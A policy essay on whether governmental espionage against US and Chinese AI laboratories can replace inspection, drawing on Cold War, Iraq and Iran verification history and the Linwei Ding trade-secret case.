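# Espionage against rival AI laboratories: what it can replace and how it can escalate

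## What a government wants to know about a rival's AI programme

Espionage against an AI laboratory means secretly collecting information that the laboratory is trying to protect. Governments do it, and so do people acting for a government's benefit. The targets are mostly private companies, because companies build the strongest models in both the United States (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) and China (firms such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Zhipu). Both governments treat the technology as a source of military and economic power, and neither lets the other inspect its AI programme.

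That leaves each government guessing about the other's programme. A government can spy to find out more, but a spy inside a laboratory's network looks a lot like a saboteur to the people defending it. The worry is that governments without access will spy, that defenders will mistake the spying for preparation for an attack, and that this mistake will lead to retaliation. How seriously to take this worry depends first on how much a government can learn without spying.

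### What outsiders can see

A government assessing a rival's AI programme wants to know roughly five things: how capable the rival's best unreleased model is, what the rival is training now, which research methods it uses, how well it tests and controls its systems, and what its leaders intend to do with them.

A government can assess the capability of a rival's released models fairly easily. Chinese developers often publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model, and anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and test it as thoroughly as they like. American officials test Chinese models this way. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party spent much of 2026 jointly investigating Chinese models. The Homeland Security Committee reported that the US National Institute of Standards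 and Technology had judged a model from Zhipu the most capable at cyber operations of any open-weight model yet released. An American developer had found that the same model could build complete software exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees concluded that Washington could no longer assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity.

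All of that concerns a model Zhipu chose to publish. It shows the minimum the company can do, but nobody outside knows how much more capable its private models are. Only insiders know about a company's best unreleased model unless the company announces it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. China's government can learn somewhat less about American models from outside, because the leading American companies mostly keep their weights private and sell access over the internet, where testers can use the models only with safeguards on.

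What a laboratory is training this month does leave traces outside, but coarse ones. A large training run needs a building full of chips, and satellites can photograph the building, its cooling plant and its power lines. Trade records help too. Washington licenses sales of Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip that Chinese firms may buy, so it can count the orders. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom Reuters quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), spoke of a "paucity of orders" as Chinese firms tried to build up their own supply. But chips that China makes for itself appear in no American licence file, and a photograph of a data centre cannot by itself show whether the machines are training a new model or answering customers of an old one. The size, purpose and progress of a particular run are inside knowledge. (In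 the same week the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese firms rent computing power. One side effect, probably, is to push more of their work onto machines that Washington finds harder to watch.)

Research methods are partly visible because laboratories publish papers, but readers can misinterpret them. DeepSeek drew worldwide attention for a training cost of $5.6 million, although its researchers had warned in their paper that the figure covered only the final run and not the experiments before it. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that three US agencies (the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) wrote in a joint advisory in September 2026 that the figure also leaves out the cost of data DeepSeek had extracted from American models. If the agencies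 are right, people who used the figure to judge Chinese research efficiency misjudged the programme from a public document. Failed experiments, data recipes and unpublished tricks stay inside the company, and a competitor would often value them more than the paper.

Testing and control are even harder to judge from a distance. An outsider can check whether a released model refuses dangerous requests, but not who inside the company can copy the weights, what alarming behaviour appeared in internal tests, or whether anyone has the authority to stop a training run. A rival government has good reason to care about these things, because a badly controlled model could cause harm across borders and a badly guarded one could end up with a third party.

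A government also wants to know what its rival's leaders intend. Some intentions are public. The House committees note that China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". It is less clear what Beijing or Washington would do with a decisive lead. Intelligence analysts distinguish secrets, which somebody knows and a spy could steal, from mysteries, which nobody knows yet, and this question is probably a mystery. An engineer at DeepSeek could not answer it. A source close to the political leadership might do better, but leaders change their minds and may not have decided yet.

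### Degrees of consent

The ways of finding these things out differ mainly in how far the other side agrees to them.

Cooperative access means that a state lets a rival obtain information through inspections, shared tests, visits, data exchange or official talks. The state that grants it sets the terms and can usually withdraw access.

National technical means are a state's own tools for remote monitoring, such as satellites, which it uses to check on another state without entering its territory. The monitored state does not invite this, but states have sometimes agreed to tolerate it. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means of verification.

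Espionage gathers information without the rival's consent. A government can use a human source, meaning a person with access to protected information who passes it to an outside party, knowingly or not. It can also use an intrusion, which is unauthorised entry into a computer network for any purpose.

Real cases don't always fit one of these categories. A foreign official who pays for a chatbot subscription to try it out is an ordinary customer. If the same official opens a thousand accounts under false names to get round the company's limits, the company has not agreed to that, even though every question still goes through its public service.

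### Assessment, theft and sabotage

A government may want to assess a rival's AI programme, steal its technology, or prepare to damage the programme. Public discussion tends to conflate these aims under the word "spying".

To assess a rival's AI programme, a government might need only a few pages of internal test results, or a schedule showing when a large training run will finish. The laboratory can still do everything it could do before. Theft means taking the weights, source code or chip designs themselves, which leaves the victim with its own copy but a smaller lead. One example is the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a US jury convicted of economic espionage. Sabotage means deliberately damaging, corrupting or slowing a rival's project. Preparing for it may involve taking no documents at all, but the saboteur needs lasting access to the systems that run the training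 and enough knowledge of them to do harm later. Military planners call such preparation "operational preparation of the environment".

Theft, assessment and sabotage overlap in practice. Stolen weights also allow the best possible assessment, because the thief can run the model and measure it. A map of a company's network helps a spy find test results in much the same way as it helps a saboteur corrupt a training run. The distinction still matters for judging evidence, because most of what governments disclose about spying on AI companies concerns theft, which prosecutors can charge and companies can price. A spy who only found out how good a model was would leave much less to present in court. The public record is therefore probably a poor guide to how much assessment goes on.

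A developer can also copy the capability of a rival's model without breaking into a network. It can use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one, and for this it only has to send questions to a public service and keep the replies. Stan reports that in their September 2026 advisory the three US agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's international name) of doing this on an industrial scale since late 2024, partly through fraudulent accounts.

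### Official contact from Geneva to Shenzhen

The US and Chinese governments have talked about AI on and off since 2024, but there is no public record of either letting the other inspect a laboratory or test an unreleased model.

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to open a government dialogue on AI at a summit near San Francisco in November 2023. Officials met in Geneva for one day, on 14 May 2024, and issued no joint statement. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai describe that round as an exercise in diplomacy and scientific communication. No second round followed under Biden, although he and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

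More than two years passed before the next government dialogue. Donald Trump and Xi took up the subject again in Beijing in May 2026. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that the two delegations would set up a protocol to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the strongest models. A few days later, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to hold talks between the two governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Stan (2026) noted in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that nobody signed anything.

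The talks took place in September, as part of a round of trade negotiations in the United States. A Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson called them the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). They were also the first AI talks of any kind under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The Fudan analysts think the venue changed for a practical reason, which is that trade negotiators meet often and have a fairly stable channel. They expected the agenda to focus more on trade matters such as export controls.

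When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced that they would continue the dialogue in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Their statements match almost word for word, except that the White House used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts it cited thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

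In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, by Bessent's account, agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). By early December, there was no public sign that the separate November round had taken place. The two leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

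Very little of this gives either side access to the other's AI programme. The two sides can usefully swap advice on how to test a model without learning what the other's tests found, and an incident channel carries only what the sender decides to send. In Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former US officials argue more hopefully that safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That seems right up to a point, since a delegation reveals something by what it asks about and what it avoids. But delegates choose what to disclose, and trade negotiators may know little about what their country's laboratories are training.

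So the two governments did not lose official access to each other's AI programmes. They never had it.

### Informal access

Informal openness has narrowed, though unevenly. American companies used to publish a good deal. In 2020 OpenAI disclosed the size of GPT-3 and the make-up of its training data, but in 2023 it withheld both for GPT-4, citing competition and safety. In the summer of 2024 it also moved to cut off users in China.

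Contact between scientists has also become harder. When the United States and China renewed their science and technology agreement in December 2024, they limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies. Early in 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Engineers who stay at home can still publish, but foreign colleagues can't talk to them after a conference presentation and so lose a chance to learn which published ideas actually worked.

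Some channels for dialogue remain open. R. David Edelman, a former White House official, spent seven years in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security between American and Chinese experts, which he discussed in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). Participants in such "track II" meetings, as diplomats call them, can speak more freely than officials but have no power to grant access to a laboratory.

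Released model weights are the best open evidence Washington still has of what Chinese laboratories can build, but the releases may not continue. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. If it does, American testers will no longer be able to examine those models directly. Such testing has probably taught Washington more than any of the official meetings.

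## Whether spying can replace inspection

If Beijing stops releasing its best models, and neither government opens its laboratories to the other, both will rely more on satellites and spies. How well these can replace inspection depends on what the governments want the information for. A government that only wants to correct its own estimate of a rival can use stolen information about as well as information the rival handed over. But two governments trying to reach an agreement need facts that both accept, which spying rarely produces.

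### Five differences

Inspection can be more complete than espionage. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes how inspectors could, with the host's permission, visit data centres and chip factories, interview a developer's staff, audit the records of training runs and perhaps review code. A spy might get the same records, and even a document the host would have hidden from inspectors, but sees only what one source or one intrusion can reach. Inspectors with the right to visit every site can eventually conclude, with some confidence, that something isn't there, whereas an intelligence agency that finds nothing can't tell whether there was nothing to find or it recruited the wrong person.

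Spying sometimes provides more recent information than inspection. Inspectors usually come on agreed dates, though cameras and seals can monitor a site between visits. An intruder in a company's network may be able to read test results the day they are produced. Human sources are slower, because they may wait months for a safe chance to pass anything on.

It also matters whether a government can show its findings to the other side. Inspectors take samples in front of the host, but a government that learned the same fact from a spy often can't show its evidence to anyone without exposing the person or device that supplied it. If it does show the evidence, the other side can always call it a forgery. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts national intelligence as one of six separate layers that could support an AI agreement. It notes that states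 have long experience with intelligence and may be able to use it without the other side's cooperation, but that it is adversarial, its results would be hard for third parties to check, and its effectiveness is uncertain.

People tend to overlook that inspection also helps the inspected state reassure its rival. A government that is keeping its promises can let inspectors in and prove it. It can't do this through its rival's spies because it doesn't know who they are, and if it did know and steered them towards the right files, the rival would have good reason to distrust the files.

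Finally, discovering a spy causes alarm that an inspector's presence does not, because the inspector has a right to be there. When a state catches a spy, the spy's information stops, usually at a moment the spying government did not choose, and the scandal can spoil whatever else the two governments were trying to do.

### The U-2 and Open Skies

On 21 July 1955, at a summit in Geneva, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange blueprints of their military installations and let each other's aircraft photograph them. The proposal became known as Open Skies. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, told Eisenhower the same day that it was a scheme for spying, and the Soviet government rejected it. The rejection made sense from the Soviet side, because the country was weaker than it pretended to be and part of its security depended on Americans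 not finding out.

Eisenhower already had an alternative in the U-2, a spy plane he had approved in November 1954. The CIA would fly it at about 70,000 feet, where planners hoped Soviet radar would not track it. It first flew over the Soviet Union on 4 July 1956. At the time, the US Air Force believed the Soviets had almost a hundred of their new Bison heavy bombers. The July flights photographed nine long-range bomber bases and found no Bisons at any of them. American analysts cut their estimates, and talk of a "bomber gap" faded.

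The U-2 flights were about as good as espionage gets. They calmed one side, because Eisenhower could resist demands for more bombers when he knew something that Moscow had refused to show him.

The flights did less to settle the argument about missiles. Eisenhower worried about every mission and approved only about two dozen over Soviet territory in four years, so analysts could not rule out missile sites in the large areas that no American camera had covered. They did not cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 intercontinental missile launchers until September 1961, when satellites were photographing far more of the country. In the meantime Democrats, including John F. Kennedy, attacked Eisenhower over a "missile gap" that he had good reason to doubt, and he would not publish the photographs that might have answered them. In October 1961 a Pentagon official described the true balance in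 a speech. The speech humiliated Khrushchev, and some historians count it among his reasons for sending missiles to Cuba the following year.

Soviet radar had tracked the U-2 from the start. Moscow protested within days of the first flights but complained little afterwards, because a louder protest would have revealed that it couldn't shoot the aircraft down. On 1 May 1960, a Soviet missile brought down Francis Gary Powers's U-2 near Sverdlovsk, and Washington claimed that a weather plane had strayed off course. On 7 May, Khrushchev revealed that the pilot was alive and in Soviet custody.

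Eisenhower accepted responsibility four days later. When a summit of the four great powers opened in Paris on 16 May, Khrushchev demanded an apology, did not get one, and left. He also withdrew his invitation for Eisenhower to visit the Soviet Union. The leaders had hoped to make progress towards a ban on nuclear tests, but a partial ban came only in 1963. The two sides were deadlocked over Berlin, so it is hard to say how much the summit would have achieved anyway. But Eisenhower lost whatever chance there was, along with the spy flights. By luck, American satellites began returning usable film that August.

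### Iraq, with inspectors and without

Inspection can also give an incomplete picture. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon before 1991 while international inspectors were visiting its declared facilities. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, attributes this to the design of the inspection system, which concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

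After the Gulf War the UN Security Council gave inspectors much stronger rights. It created the UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, to dismantle Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and gave the nuclear work to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Foreign intelligence helped from the beginning. In June 1991 inspectors following American leads caught Iraqi trucks carrying away undeclared uranium enrichment equipment, and photographed the equipment while Iraqi guards fired over their heads.

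UNSCOM had no intelligence service of its own, and Iraq kept hiding things. From 1996 UNSCOM's inspectors eavesdropped on the Iraqi units they suspected of moving documents and equipment, with help from American, British and Israeli intelligence. The Washington Post reported in March 1999 that American intelligence had also hidden its own listening equipment in UNSCOM's monitoring system, without telling UNSCOM, and had used it to listen to the Iraqi military.

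By then UNSCOM's inspectors had left Iraq. They withdrew on 16 December 1998, hours before the United States and Britain began four days of bombing. Some of the bombs hit the security services whose concealment methods UNSCOM had been studying. Iraq had called the inspectors spies for years and now had some proof, and it kept inspectors out for almost four years.

Those four years are a fair test of whether spying can replace inspection. The US Senate's intelligence committee later found that after 1998 American agencies had no human source inside Iraq reporting on its weapons programmes. They worked from satellite images, intercepts, defectors and old UNSCOM findings. In October 2002 they judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Their claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories was based mainly on one Iraqi engineer in Germany,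 code-named Curveball. American intelligence officers had not questioned him themselves, and he later admitted making the story up.

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and visited hundreds of sites in less than four months. Hans Blix, who led the UN's new inspection commission, later recalled that his teams had found something at only three of the sites that intelligence agencies recommended, and no banned weapons at any of them. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme and that documents about an alleged Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. The United States invaded two weeks later, and its search teams found no stockpiles.

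The lack of inspectors only partly explains the mistake. Some American analysts doubted parts of the nuclear case on the same evidence, so better analysis might have helped. The inspectors' findings also failed to persuade a government that had largely made up its mind. But the inspectors reached the correct conclusion in a few months, which the agencies with larger budgets had failed to do. Saddam Hussein could have used inspection to reassure Washington much earlier, but he apparently preferred to keep Iran guessing about what he had.

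### Iran since June 2025

The IAEA was losing track of Iran's nuclear programme before anyone bombed it. Iran stopped applying the agency's broader inspection rules in February 2021, and the agency has not since entered the workshops where Iran makes centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) notes that by May 2025 the agency had admitted that it no longer had "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of the programme.

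On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The chronology in the agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) shows that it regained little access. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Under a deal struck in Cairo in September, inspectors entered undamaged facilities but, PBS News reported, not the bombed ones. Iran cancelled the deal on 20 November. American and Israeli forces attacked again on 28 February 2026, and the agency stopped its work once more. Since then it has inspected very little besides the undamaged power plant at Bushehr.

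The last firm figure for Iran's most sensitive material dates from 13 June 2025. The IAEA estimated that Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reports that this would be enough for ten nuclear weapons by the agency's standard, if enriched further. The agency can't say how much of it exists now, in what form, or where. As the strikes began, Iran told the agency that it had taken "special measures" to protect its nuclear material and would explain them in due time (quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*).

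Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and IAEA inspectors planned to visit it on the 13th, the day the bombing started. In November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

The agency has filled some of the gap with commercial satellite images. In February 2026 it saw regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored its more highly enriched uranium. But Bloomberg Government's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026) reported that the inspectors did not know what the activity was for. Independent analysts have the same problem at Pickaxe Mountain, an underground site near Natanz. Bermudez (2026), in *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in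 2026 Construction Activity*, found more building there in 2026 than at any earlier time, but satellite images can't show what is inside the mountain. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026) lists Pickaxe Mountain among several other places where the uranium might be, and criticizes the agency's June report for giving no information about any of them.

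American intelligence officials sound far more certain than the IAEA about Iran's uranium. On 5 December 2026, CIA Director John Ratcliffe called US intelligence on Iran "exquisite" and said the United States knew where the uranium was, according to i24NEWS's *CIA chief* (2026). Weeks earlier, the IAEA had warned that it could not verify the stockpile's location or size.

Both statements could be true. American agencies can watch a tunnel entrance continuously, intercept calls and pay informants, and the IAEA can do none of that. In June 2026 US intelligence sources told CNN that Iran was collapsing tunnels and mining the approaches to its stockpile (relayed by Crissy, 2026, in *Iran seals uranium stockpiles, complicating US transfer plans*). Spying can also help reveal what a government is willing to concede, which inspectors don't try to find out. In meetings shortly before Donald Trump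 announced a deal with Tehran, Ratcliffe reportedly warned him that Iran was unwilling to make nuclear concessions (The Jerusalem Post, *Iran unwilling to make nuclear concessions, CIA director warns, citing US intelligence*).

But outsiders have only Ratcliffe's word for it, and after 2002 that is not enough for most governments. Chatham House argues that diplomacy without inspectors depends on each country's own intelligence, so negotiators have no agreed facts to start from. Iran can't clear itself either. If it has left all the uranium under the rubble and, as it claims, can't reach it, American spies may know this, but Iran gets no credit unless Washington chooses to say so. Ratcliffe said in the same interview that he does not trust the word of the leaders of America's main adversaries, according to PBS News' *CIA chief says Russia won't end Ukraine war this winter* (2026). That is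 normal for a spy chief, and it means that a promise from Tehran carries very little weight in Washington unless inspectors can check it.

### Where AI is different

Spying on an AI programme is more like spying on Iran's tunnels than on a Soviet airfield. The U-2 settled the bomber question because analysts could count the aircraft in its photographs and learn from the count most of what they wanted to know about the threat. AI has no equivalent of bombers or missile silos to count. Data centres come closest, but outsiders haven't counted even those very well.

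*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites work by the research group Epoch AI, which used public sources to locate facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million chips to their owners, but ownership doesn't reveal their location. The group was looking only for large, visible sites, so an intelligence agency could surely do better. Satellites reliably find facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as dangerous training comes to need fewer chips, the search for hidden computing power will be the first part of an AI agreement to break down.

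A state that wanted to hide a large data centre could, for example, build it underwater or in an old mine. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that satellites could probably track the construction of an underwater centre but that finding a finished one would be much harder. An old mine would be more practical because large training runs currently need a lot of hands-on repair, which is the main obstacle to using an underwater centre.

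Even if a government knew where all of a rival's chips were, it wouldn't know what they had produced. Inspection should have a bigger advantage over spying here than it had with bombers, because inspectors could in principle test the model or rerun part of its training to check the developer's account. However, nobody has built that kind of inspection yet. Baker and colleagues found that the technical methods, which use security features in AI chips or monitoring devices attached to them, still need substantial research before states could trust them. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could start sooner. One reason to expect governments to choose espionage is that it is already available, while inspection mostly isn't.

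A spy could do better than an inspector at finding hidden copies of a model. Nuclear inspectors can weigh a kilogram of uranium, seal the container and rely on that measurement later, because the uranium can only be in one place at a time. But a company that deletes a model in front of inspectors may have a copy elsewhere, and no visit to the first site will reveal it. A well-placed employee might reveal it, although a spy who hears of no copy hasn't proved that there isn't one.

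The ease of copying also makes hosts more nervous about inspections. A laboratory that lets a rival's experts near its model weights has to worry that they will leave with a copy, whereas the managers of a nuclear plant did not worry that an inspector would take the uranium.

Intelligence about AI models also goes out of date quickly. The IAEA's figure for Iran's uranium is eighteen months old and still useful, because uranium stored in a tunnel doesn't become more enriched. An estimate of a rival's best AI model that old is close to useless. Zhipu's open model took only about five months to match Mythos Preview at building exploits. A human source who needs three months to deliver test results may be describing a model that the laboratory has already replaced. Governments that care about speed will therefore want access to the laboratory's network rather than wait for a human source, but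 network intrusion is the kind of spying that looks most like sabotage.

Human sources may also get scarcer. Baker and colleagues counted 287 people credited as contributors to GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Each of them is a potential whistleblower or recruit. As AI systems take over more of the research, a laboratory will be able to keep its most sensitive work among fewer people. (Doubts about how much a government can see also trouble proposals to deter rival AI projects by threatening to sabotage them.)

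### Tips for inspectors, and suspicion of inspectors

The best argument for combining spying with inspection is that nuclear inspection has worked this way for decades. The IAEA has no spies, and giving it some would frighten its members, so governments with intelligence services tip it off about suspicious sites and its inspectors visit them. Baker and colleagues note that the agency has often learned of violations from these tips rather than on its own. Baker's earlier review found no known major failure in the strongest of the widely used nuclear verification systems.

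North Korea's case shows how spying and inspection can work together. In 1992 inspectors took samples at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that did not match the country's account of how much plutonium it had made. American satellite photographs showed two buildings where it might have been hiding the waste, and in February 1993 the IAEA's board viewed the photographs and backed a demand for access. Inspectors would not have known where to go without the photographs, which could not by themselves prove what the buildings held. North Korea refused access and announced the next month that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

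Spying also makes declarations more honest. A government declaring its sites to inspectors doesn't know which ones its rival has already found, so it risks being caught if it leaves one out. The same would hold for AI. A state that wanted an undeclared data centre under the sea would have to hire one of the few firms that know how to build one, as Baker and colleagues point out, and somebody at the firm might talk. Inspectors can also correct spies' mistakes, as Blix's teams did in Iraq, but this helps only if decision-makers are willing to listen.

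Spying can also undermine inspection. If the host government believes that everything inspectors see will reach its enemy's intelligence services, it will see each visit as reconnaissance. It then restricts the visits, the inspectors learn less, and the enemy spies more to make up for it, which confirms the government's suspicion. The UNSCOM inspections in Iraq ended roughly this way.

Iran now makes the argument openly. In November 2026 it told IAEA members that it had no "solid guarantee" that inspectors' findings would not be used for further attacks, since the United States sits on the agency's board and will learn of them. It also pointed to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme (The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran may be making this argument because it has something to hide, but the argument is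 hard to answer because the United States does have that seat and has bombed the sites.

Spying also helped inspectors in Iran, though it later helped to discredit them. In January 2018 Israeli agents stole a large part of Iran's nuclear archive from a warehouse in Tehran. Israel shared information with the IAEA, and inspectors following such leads found traces of uranium at places that Iran had never declared. Undeclared material and activities at such places were central to the IAEA board's finding against Iran on 12 June 2025, one day before Israel attacked. Israel had almost certainly planned the attack well before the vote, but from Tehran the sequence looks like theft, inspection, condemnation and bombing. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (Alvira, 2026) describes how Iran responded with missiles and a political campaign against the agency and its director.

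How much spying undermines inspections seems to depend on who is inspecting whom. Iraq and Iran were weaker states under threat of attack, and neither had inspectors in the United States. Washington and Moscow inspected each other's missile bases from 1988 under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and each side assumed that some of the other's inspectors worked for intelligence services. The inspections went ahead anyway, because each side got as much access as it gave and neither could safely bomb the other. The United States and China are much closer to that situation than to Iraq's.

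Even so, an AI agreement could easily repeat UNSCOM's mistake. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty under which American and Chinese intelligence agencies would do their own checking alongside a joint technical body, which would give both governments all the information it received or produced. This equal treatment would help make the arrangement acceptable to the two governments. The companies might object more, since anything an inspector wrote down about their training methods would go straight to the rival state.

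The UN chose the opposite rule after UNSCOM. Blix's commission employed its own inspectors instead of borrowing them from governments, and he insisted that intelligence flow only from governments to inspectors. Iraq gave his teams fairly prompt access to the sites they asked for. But they had less than four months before the invasion, too short a time to know whether the one-way rule would have lasted, and governments that give tips usually want something in return.

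## Human sources: the Linwei Ding case and the cases since

An employee of an AI company can tell a foreign government things that satellites can't see and few documents record, such as which experiments failed and what worries the managers. Employees also have access to the company's buildings and computer systems, so they don't need to break in. Yet there is little public evidence that any government has recruited someone inside a leading AI laboratory. The best-known case seemed to be an example when the former Google engineer Linwei Ding was convicted, but almost seven months later a judge threw out the part of the verdict that concerned espionage.

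### What Ding copied

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres, where the company trains its AI models. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), on 21 May 2022 he started copying text from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop. He then converted the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account, and continued doing this until May 2023.

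Pasting the text was a crude method, but it worked even though Google logged file transfers and ran a system meant to catch leaks. A company security manager told the jury that pasting stripped out the information that identified the text as Google's, according to the trial chronology in Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

Published figures for how much Ding took differ because they measure different things. Prosecutors said he uploaded 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Only part of that material was secret enough to matter in court. More than two thousand pages contained trade secrets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, and the jury had just over 100 documents to work through, according to Bloomberg Government's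 *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

The secrets concerned computing infrastructure. They covered the design of Google's own AI chips, the machines that hold them, a custom network card, and the software that lets thousands of chips work on one job. Prosecutors grouped the secrets into seven categories, none of which was model weights.

### Two companies in China

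In June 2022, less than a month after the uploads began, the chief executive of a young Beijing company called Rongshu wrote to Ding about becoming its chief technology officer. The offer was 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), plus a bonus and shares. Ding spent the following winter in China and met investors on Rongshu's behalf without telling Google.

By the end of May 2023 Ding had founded his own company, Zhisuan, based in Shanghai. It planned to build a cluster management system, the software that decides which chips in a data centre do which work. MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme for start-ups, accepted Zhisuan and arranged an investment in return for 7% of the company. On 24 November Ding pitched Zhisuan to investors at a MiraclePlus conference in Beijing. A few days later he sent colleagues a Zhisuan document about Google's computing platform that included the line "We just need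 to replicate and upgrade it".

The Chinese government figures in the case only from that autumn. In November Ding circulated slides citing national policies that encourage AI. In December he prepared an application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, one of many through which China offers money and facilities to people who bring back expertise from abroad. In it he wrote that his product would help China's computing infrastructure match the international level. In a memo from the same month, Zhisuan named government agencies and universities as customers it hoped to win. At the trial, prosecutors presented evidence that Ding meant to help two state-controlled entities, one with an AI supercomputer and the other with custom chips.

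### How Google found out

As far as the indictment shows, Google noticed nothing until 2 December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account while in China. He told a company investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement saying he had deleted everything. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing.

Ding resigned on 26 December. Three days later, Google learned that he had appeared at the MiraclePlus conference, searched his past network activity and found the uploads he had made over a year. Security footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office door on three days when Ding was in China. This was risky because Google's systems were supposed to raise an alarm when somebody badged in at one place and logged in from another. FBI agents searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

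Google's logs had recorded Ding's uploads all along, but nobody looked at them closely until he had copied more files and was found to be running a company publicly. A recruited spy would have no need to run a company publicly.

### From conviction to acquittal

A grand jury indicted Ding in March 2024 for stealing trade secrets. A broader indictment in February 2025 charged him with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, with one count of each crime for each category of secret. Under US law, economic espionage means stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agent. Each count carries up to 15 years in prison, compared with 10 for theft.

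Ding's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the espionage charges because no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria refused, since the statute contains no such requirement, Courthouse News reported. But in June 2025 he wrote that the claim that Ding was trying to benefit China rather than himself "seems dubious", according to Law360.

The trial lasted 11 days in January 2026. A foreign-policy expert and a computer scientist testified for the prosecution that AI was a priority for Beijing and that Google's technology was very valuable. A technical expert for the defence said nobody could replicate Google's systems from the documents and that competitors would gain little from them. An FBI agent told jurors that Ding had used a fake email account to impersonate a Google vice-president he had named as a reference. His lawyer argued that Ding had never used,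 transferred or tried to sell the documents, and prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded them to anyone, according to The Wire China.

On 29 January the jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

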